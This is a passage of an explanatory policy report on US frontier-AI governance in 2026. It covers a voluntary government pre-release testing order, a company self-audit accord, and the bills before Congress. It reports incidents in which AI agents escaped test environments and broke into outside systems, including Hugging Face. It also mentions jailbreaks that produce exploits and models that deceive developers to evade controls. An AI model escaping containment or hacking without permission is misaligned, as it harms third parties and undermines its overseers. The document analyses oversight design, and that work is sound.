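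Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on day 60 and to the public on day 90. It asks on day 0 whether the model is covered, the NSA answers yes on day 20, and the government has access from day 30 to day 60. If the answer had come on day 45, the company could have given the government 15 days of access and kept to its schedule, because the order sets a maximum length for access but no minimum. Or it could have delayed both releases by 15 days to give the evaluators the full 30 days.

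On day 50, the evaluators find a jailbreak that reliably gets working exploits out of the protected version. Engineers need 12 days to build a better filter and the evaluators need 5 more to attack it, so the repair is finished on day 67. The company can hold the model back until then, but the government would have had access for 37 days, a week longer than the order provides for, so the company would have to agree to the extra time. If it still wants partners to have a 30-day head start, the public release moves to day 97.

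The company could also release the model to partners on day 60 as planned and install the new filter a week later. This seems reasonable for this flaw because the partners are a small, known group, and some of them want working exploits to test their own defences. The evaluators would have to check the filter after the order's window had closed, but they could do that under a CAISI agreement, which also covers later testing. If the flaw had let outsiders into the partners' accounts, waiting would be better.

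Suppose that on day 55 the company finishes a new version that is noticeably better at programming. The order has no rule for this. If the government treats the new version as a separate model and the company allows a full access window, that window runs from day 55 to day 85, and the public gets the new version on day 115.

| What happens | Government access | Release to partners | Public release |
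|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | Days 30–60 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Late fix, finished before partners get the model | Days 30–67 | Day 67 | Day 97 |
| Late fix, installed while partners use the model | Days 30–60, plus a later check | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| New version with its own window | Days 55–85 | Day 85 | Day 115 |

The new version delays the release by 25 days, much longer than the late fix does. The company could avoid this delay by releasing the older version on schedule and the better one afterwards. It could also stop improving the model on day 30 to simplify testing, but few companies would want to leave a better version unused for two months.

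The order requires very little government paperwork for release. No official has to approve the release, and Section 3 doesn't provide for a certificate that the company could show customers. The developer opens access when it is ready, and testing may continue afterward under a CAISI agreement.

### Staff, secure systems and clearances

During those 60 days, the company needs someone to manage its dealings with the government, a lawyer to handle the terms, security engineers to control access, and researchers to answer technical questions and fix safeguards. Levi and colleagues advise developers to test their models' hacking abilities themselves beforehand, write procedures for protecting intellectual property during the review, and consider which staff will need security clearances.

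Clearances are likely to take the longest. A company can't apply for them on its own, because a government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the vetting often takes months. A developer that starts seeking clearances on day 0 is unlikely to have them by day 30. If the only cleared person at the company is a lawyer, evaluators could explain exactly how they got past a filter, but the lawyer would not be allowed to tell the engineers who have to fix it. At least one of the people who build the safeguards should probably be cleared.

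Most of this work takes about as much effort at a small company as at a large one. If it takes eight people full time, that is 0.2% of the staff of a developer with 4,000 employees and 20% of the staff of one with 40. The large company probably already has employees with security clearances and a Washington office, and it can keep selling its older models while the new one is delayed. The small company may have only one model worth selling, and in a market where competitors release something new every few weeks, it could lose much of its advantage in a month's delay.

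Small developers also have more trouble finding out what they would be agreeing to. Semafor pointed out that companies which missed the August briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. One public way to approach CAISI is a short form on NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 page mainly for researchers, job-seekers and non-profits. The same page describes CAISI's work with leading companies as "support" in evaluating their best models, and a small developer might need that support more than they do. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford large teams to attack their own products, but for a company with 40 employees, a few weeks of testing by government hackers could be the most thorough security test its model ever gets.

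## Companies' own controls and outside audits under the September 2026 accord

Each review under the June order covers one model, shortly before trusted partners receive it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord under which each company monitors its own models, hires an outside auditor to check the monitoring, and reports to its own board. The company signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

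The companies that signed the accord differ slightly from those that let CAISI test their models. Microsoft signed a testing agreement in May but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among CAISI's five partners in May.

### One document with two names

The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the text. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as it does in CAISI's new name.

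Reports differ even on the accord's length. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page one. The counts differ because the second page holds the signatures.

Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

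### The four layers

The first layer is internal controls, under which the company's own staff monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as the developer intends), both in training and in use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also requires controls to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems when nobody meant them to. This is much broader than the June order, which mentions only hacking and applies only when a release is planned. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been subject to these controls from their first day of training.

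In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The accord doesn't explicitly require this team to be separate from the engineers who run the controls, but its checks would be of little use if it weren't.

In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The company chooses this auditor. The text quoted in the press doesn't set qualifications for the auditor or a minimum level of access, and it doesn't bar the auditor from selling the company other services.

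The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Nobody outside the company is listed as a recipient of these reports.

Suppose a company requires every test of an AI agent to run with the agent's internet connection blocked. Engineers set up the block and an alarm (layer one). The internal team checks whether the block was on in a sample of past tests (layer two). The outside auditor checks a new sample or tries to get out of the test environment (layer three). If the team or the auditor finds a gap, the board committee is told and asks the chief executive when it will be closed (layer four).

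An audit's chance of catching failures depends heavily on how many tests the auditor checks. If the company ran 10,000 tests and the block was off in 100 of them, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures (roughly 0.99^50). If the auditor checks 300, that chance falls to about 5%. The accord sets no sample size, and one unblocked test may be enough for a break-in.

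The board committee gives worried engineers a route around their managers, so on paper it looks like the most useful layer. However, it can only act on what reaches it, and it also needs some power over the chief executive. OpenAI had already set up a safety committee on its board in 2024, but on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even directors who are formally independent of him keep their seats only as long as he wants them there.

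### How an audit differs from a government test

An audit of a company's controls doesn't measure what its models can do, so an auditor could truthfully report that all the controls work without knowing whether the newest model can take over a bank's network. Government evaluators could measure that ability precisely and still not learn that the company had left its own test environment open to the internet.

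| | Government testing | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | The abilities and safeguards of one model | A company's controls, across all its frontier models |
| Who examines | Federal evaluators, some with classified knowledge of attacks | Company staff, then an auditor the company picks |
| Who pays | The government pays its evaluators, and the company pays the staff who help them | Presumably the company, though the published terms don't mention fees |
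| When | Mostly in the weeks before release | During training and use |
| Who learns the result | Federal agencies, and the developer "as appropriate" | The company's board committee |

The two designs therefore fill each other's gaps fairly well, though they would do so better if the results were shared. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring regularly missed escaped agents, the NSA and CAISI would want to know before they tested that company's next model, but the accord doesn't require anyone to tell them.

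### The safety policies that companies already had

Auditors need a standard to check companies against. The accord doesn't define a dangerous level of ability or specify what a company must do when a model reaches one, but all six signers had already published safety policies that try to do both.

Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, the research group that helped examine OpenAI's Hugging Face transcripts, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then twelve companies had one. The policies describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond with information security, safeguards on use, and accountability measures. METR's list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,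 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

OpenAI rated the two Astra models "Critical" under one of these policies. OpenAI did not need the government's agreement to define "Critical", and it can rewrite the definition.

If auditors judge companies against these policies, each company will be held to a standard it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises to shut down any agent that reaches the internet without permission, and another promises only to record it. If an agent does this at both companies and each only records it, the company with the stricter policy fails its audit and the other passes. Over time that would reward vague promises, unless the companies agree on a common minimum.

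Under the accord, the signers agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. If those meetings produce a shared list of controls, auditors could apply it to all six companies. But the companies with the weakest controls will also take part, and they have an obvious reason to keep the list short.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, five weeks after the signing, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was moving, not whether its controls worked, so the report isn't an audit under the accord. But it is a good test of the basic idea, because an outside group examined a frontier developer using the company's internal data and published a conclusion.

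METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help to build their successors has less time to test each one, and because each better model could speed up the research further. Progress on tasks with less clear goals, which the estimate doesn't cover, may be slower.

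Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI makes research faster would be useful to every competitor, including those with weaker safety practices. But the account would also be commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to hide it even without any safety concerns.

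METR saw the redacted evidence, but its readers could not. Readers who trust METR still learn nearly as much as they would from the full version, but readers who don't trust it have little evidence for checking its conclusions. METR was also able to disclose how important the redacted material was, which a more timid auditor might have left out.

In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that a company's consent to a review doesn't guarantee a favorable result. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's finding about current acceleration doesn't necessarily conflict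 with that statement, because the policy may require a bigger speed-up than METR found. So much of the evidence is redacted that an outsider would struggle to tell. It is also unclear how much METR's work contributed to the announcement.

Anthropic's case can't show how the other five companies would behave. Its chief executive is the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing AI development, and the company gave METR access and accepted an unwelcome conclusion. A developer with more to hide could choose a gentler auditor, offer less data, or decline to invite the same auditor back. Auditors know this and may soften a report without being asked.

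A few contract terms would help. The company could give the auditor the right to publish its conclusions without approval and to describe in general terms anything the company removes. It could also agree to send the complete version to a third party, such as CAISI, which already handles developers' secrets. The accord doesn't require or prevent any of these terms.

### The arguments over the accord

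Supporters of the accord can fairly argue that it was faster than legislation. Congress was at an impasse on AI, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional task force's proposals "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. The accord, a one-page promise, took effect the day it was signed. It is also easier to revise than a statute, which helps when the hardest hacking test can go from unbeaten to useless in a few months. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

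Expertise is a weaker argument, at least as Trump made it. He told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into them, but METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have both done useful work from outside. Company staff's real advantage is constant access. They can notice an agent behaving oddly in the middle of training, when no government evaluator has any reason to be there.

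The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato's reservations are more informative than its approval, because it was likely to prefer the accord to a licensing law anyway.

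Sceptics object that companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The companies' record on the 2023 White House commitments, which were also voluntary, gives the sceptics some support. Companies did well on some of those commitments and poorly on others, particularly on protecting model weights from theft.

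Companies already face liability without the accord. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. An audit could matter a great deal in such a case, because ignoring an auditor's warning would make a company look much worse to a judge. This also gives a company's lawyers a reason to want fewer warnings in writing.

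False claims about an audit might also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a developer that advertised an audit it hadn't had. Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, which were the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

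In corporate accounting, listed companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and a board committee supervises the auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress kept that arrangement but added safeguards in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, created a body to set auditing standards and inspect auditors, and made executives personally answerable for false certifications. The accord copies the earlier arrangement but leaves out most of what Congress added.

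Zuckerberg and Amodei, who both signed the accord, called it a start. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks was more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress eventually writes these duties into law, a year of voluntary audits would at least show it which controls an outsider can check.

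### Steps taken by December 2026

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). This is apparently the body that other outlets call the White House AI task force. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

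The first deadlines came on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the terms from the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
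- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Semafor said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, since anyone will be able to check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, if the company makes the name public. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also treats the hiring of auditors as the main news. But the dates are still promises, and the statement lists no consequence for missing them.

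The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum set by each company. The word "internal" suggests the second, which would not solve the problem of companies setting their own tests.

The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the companies have four weeks to choose their auditors and another month to settle the standards those auditors will apply. An accounting firm would know how to check whether a control works but might not recognise a badly designed test environment, while a specialist group such as METR has the opposite strengths and far fewer staff. A company would find it easier to choose between them if it knew what the audit would cover. A board committee that meets on the last permitted day could also be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished the same day.

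## How taking part differs from being regulated

A company that misses the accord's deadlines breaks a promise but not a law, and a developer that never contacts the NSA under the June framework breaks neither a promise nor a law. Regulation normally has six parts that such arrangements can lack. A legislature passes a statute, which puts a duty on everyone in some class, such as every airline or drug maker. An agency publishes detailed rules after taking public comment on a draft. An enforcement body checks compliance, violators face penalties, and courts can overturn the agency's decisions.

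Some regulation lacks one of these six parts. California's law on frontier models, for example, writes most of its duties into the statute and leaves few rules for an agency to add. The June framework doesn't fully have any of the six.

### Where the framework falls short of regulation

The order opens by citing the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a stock phrase. The text in the Federal Register names no particular statute as the basis for the testing, and nobody in the administration has publicly named one since. The lack of a named statute doesn't make the framework unlawful, because a President can tell agencies to offer companies a test and companies can accept. But a President generally can't create a duty for private companies by order alone, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike.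 *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that compulsory approval of AI models would need a new act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Each of these would require a company to get permission first. If a future NSA Director announced that covered models needed the agency's approval, a developer could cite this clause to argue that the order gave the Director no such power.

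The clause gives developers limited protection. It governs only how officials and judges read Section 3, so agencies can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. It also doesn't mention compulsory reporting, which burdens developers without requiring them to get permission. A later President could drop the clause by signing a new order, but that order would still need authority from a statute to bind anyone.

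The order binds federal agencies but not developers. Under Section 2, CISA has to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Section 3(b) only lists things that developers "would be able to" do.

The public did not get to comment on the rules either. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that an agency revising binding requirements must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which means taking public comments and giving reasons for each change. An agency revising voluntary standards does not have to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but a small developer or a hospital did not have the chance.

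The NSA's Director can label a model but can't inspect or fine its developer, or order the developer to hold the model back. Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it creates no new criminal authority. Companies that take part are, however, subject to an old law that makes it a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to an agency about something material to its work, even if the speaker was free to say nothing. A developer may therefore decline to answer an evaluator's question about its training data but may not knowingly give a false answer.

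Courts are the last possible source of control, but Section 5(c) of the order mostly rules them out. Like a similar sentence in most executive orders, it says the order is not intended to create a right that anyone could enforce against the government. A developer that waited three months to hear whether its model was covered therefore could not sue under the order. It could try the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge final agency action, but courts usually require that the action have legal consequences. On paper, the voluntary "covered" label has none, so the company would have to convince a judge that the label had forced it to do something.

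### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Biden's October 2023 executive order used a statute, the Defense Production Act, to require reports from anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. The Act lets the President demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity for national defence.

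These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Under the Act, a company that wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, which would have required quarterly reports and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions, and asked for public comments. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

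A company could meet this duty by reporting its results, even terrible ones, and still release the model the next day. Officials gained information but no power to stop a release. Critics still thought Biden had stretched a law about war production too far, and no court settled the question before the revocation made it moot.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety policy. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

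*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the law after its first year. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, and in return they disclose evidence that officials can check. Many practical questions are still unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their policies should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One contributor to the paper now works for the state office that receives the reports, and another for Anthropic.

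The Hugging Face break-in suggests that state laws define incidents too narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, with a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems, but no one was killed or injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents' behaviour counted as that kind of deception.

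New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

### Approval before release

Some officials had called their early plans an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). A company that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on people, and submits the results. The agency reviews the evidence, which usually takes most of a year. Once the drug is on sale, the company has to keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. The government can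 seize unapproved drugs or prosecute those who sell them. If the FDA rejects a drug, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but a developer can release a model even if the NSA never responds. This default matters more than how strict the tests are, because it determines who suffers when the government is slow. Khan describes an intermediate design that OpenAI proposed in June. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan points out that this rule would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish the tests on time.

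Drug approval also relies on the product staying the same, as a pill's ingredients do. A regulator that copied the FDA would therefore need to add a rule for model updates.

### The bills in Congress

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus on Capitol Hill and a President still opposed to regulation. The same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block models and overridden state AI laws. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills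 yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a safety policy and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor with access to unredacted records at any time.

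The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the company's precautions. This standard is loose because a very profitable and useful model could pass with a fairly alarming level of risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this let developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models, and that the bill would have displaced state laws immediately, years before the market for assessors existed.

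Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and the full text is still to come. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revision and that it is the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is licensing in the full sense, although private verifiers would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's framework, however, disclaims licensing.

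The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline in November. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the bill's one Republican sponsor. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The government would write the safety standards and could limit how fast a company's models improve. The outline also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

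None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

The table compares the framework with these binding designs. The FRONTIER row uses the July version.

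| Instrument | Statute | Who has a duty | Published rules | Enforcer | Penalty | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | None named | Nobody | No | None | None | Very little |
| Biden-era reporting | Defense Production Act | Developers above a compute threshold | Proposed, never finished | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Mostly in the statute | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
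| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Mostly in the statute | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| Drug approval | Yes | Every maker of a new drug | Yes | FDA and Justice Department | Seizure, fines, prison | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | If passed | Three tiers of developer | Three sets due within 180 days | Commerce, federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, in Washington's federal courts |
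| MONITOR Act | If passed | Developers of advanced models | By default, under federal administrative law | New Commerce regulator | No approval, no release | By default |
| SAFE AI Act draft | If passed | Frontier developers | Government safety standards | Commerce Department | Civil penalties and liability for harm | By default |

### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a developer takes in $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and has spent enough on AI to be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A week before it launches a new model, its testers find a jailbreak that produces working exploits in 30 of 100 attempts, even with the model's safeguards on. In its published safety policy, the company promises not to release a model if such attempts succeed more than 5% of the time. Its engineers need three weeks to fix the problem.

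The June framework doesn't require the company to do anything. It may launch on schedule, postpone the launch, or tell the NSA and ask for help. If it launches and criminals use the jailbreak, victims may sue it, and displeased officials may make trouble for it through informal means.

The Biden-era duty would have required the company to report the result but not to fix anything. Commerce proposed quarterly reports, so officials might have learned of the problem weeks after customers got the model.

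Launching would break California law, which would hold the company to its own 5% promise. But the largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which this company earns in about 14 minutes, while a three-week delay would cost it $21 million if it lost even 1% of its revenue for those weeks. The company could also change the promise to 50% and launch, as long as it published the new policy and a justification within 30 days. It would still have to describe its risk assessment honestly in the report on the model, and the embarrassment might well deter it more than the fine. From January, New York's law would put it in much the same position.

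If AI models needed approval as drugs do, the company couldn't launch on time. It would have to tell the regulator about the jailbreak and, after finishing the repair on day 21, wait for another review. If the review took 30 days, the model would come out on day 51, 44 days late. The MONITOR Act would probably have a similar effect, though a private verifier would do the checking.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company's verifier could see the failed test in the company's records. If the verifier decided on day 2 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have until day 5 to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the launch for up to 45 days. Defying that order could cost $10 million a day, a tenth of the company's revenue. But a jailbreak that works 30% of the time may not pose an imminent catastrophic risk. If the verifier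 decided it didn't, the company could launch, though it would risk smaller fines for breaking its own policy.

The draft SAFE AI Act would make it hard for the company to keep the failure quiet, because government evaluators would already be on site. The Secretary could block the release, and if the model fell short of the government's standards, the company might also have to stop its own engineers from using it. It is less clear that the draft's liability rule would apply, because the rule covers a model's unintended actions, and a criminal who uses a jailbreak intends what the model does.

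### Reasons to prefer voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. Officials had 60 days to produce the framework, whereas the SAFE AI Act draft would delay most of its measures for 18 months. Khan cites a discouraging precedent from cybersecurity, a 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

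Congress can move faster when the duty is simple, though. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025, because legislators had written the duties into the statute. Technical standards take longer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because licensed private verifiers could adapt their methods without waiting for new rules. Khan is less sure, because somebody would have to build the verification industry from scratch, and with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker and more independent.

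Companies may also be more candid when nobody can punish them for what they reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers attack their safeguards and then wrote about the flaws. Their lawyers might have resisted this if each flaw could bring a fine. But binding law can also encourage people to admit mistakes. American pilots have to follow federal safety rules, yet since the 1970s they have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A similar arrangement could cover flaws that a developer reports promptly and fixes. Voluntary testing also reveals nothing about the companies that stay away, which are more likely to have something to hide.

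Secrecy seems to justify classifying the test, but not making it voluntary. The argument from secrecy is that the NSA knows about real attacks it can't describe in a public rule, but Congress could require every developer above a public threshold to submit its model and let the NSA keep the test questions classified. Whether the test is voluntary or mandatory, evaluators would need clearances, and agencies would need arrangements for working together and sharing data. Khan writes that these don't yet exist in usable form.

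The constitutional doubts are more serious, at least for licensing. A rule that forbids publication without official permission is a *prior restraint*, which American courts view with great suspicion under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed with him that software could be speech. The appeals judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case never set a binding precedent.

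Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms in a model but not its weights, and that an approval scheme with proper procedures would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They support such schemes, so they may be somewhat optimistic, but they also consider slow rulemaking a bigger obstacle than free speech. The prior-restraint problem mostly concerns rules that can stop a release. A law that only required companies to test their models and report the results would be much easier to defend.

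### Reasons to prefer binding law

If one developer gives the government 30 days with its model and a rival doesn't, the rival can launch a month earlier. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts voluntary checks for everyday problems, such as unreliable business software, but not for catastrophic risks.

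Even when every company has the same duties, those duties can be harder on start-ups. Khan compares audits and compulsory tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier market. The FRONTIER Act's tiers would spare small companies most of the cost, but a small company whose model is unusually good at hacking would then escape most of the checks. Congress could have the government pay for the tests, but start-ups would still face the delay.

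Binding law also lasts longer. Congress would have to vote to repeal a duty it had written itself, so companies could plan around it for years, but any mistakes in the law would last too. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws had no expiry date. Biden's reporting duty was based on a statute, but it ended after less than 15 months because only an executive order had used that statute to impose it. The June order could end as easily.

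The last argument is about the accountability of both companies and officials. Jacobs said "no industry gets to police itself" when announcing the SAFE AI outline, and Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the June order as "voluntary" and of almost no use in protecting Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the order for the opposite reason. Lennett quotes him criticizing the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around it and cites his fear that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including its content.

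Thierer's complaint is partly an argument for some kind of law, though he would hardly welcome a licensing law. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have had to put their reasons in writing, send each order to Congress and defend it before a judge if the developer objected. An official who asks for a delay under the June framework doesn't have to do any of this.

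## Whether a company can refuse in practice

In June 2026, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to delay releasing a new model to most customers, and OpenAI agreed. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI faced a request rather than a legal order, but Anthropic's models were still offline when the request came.

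### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

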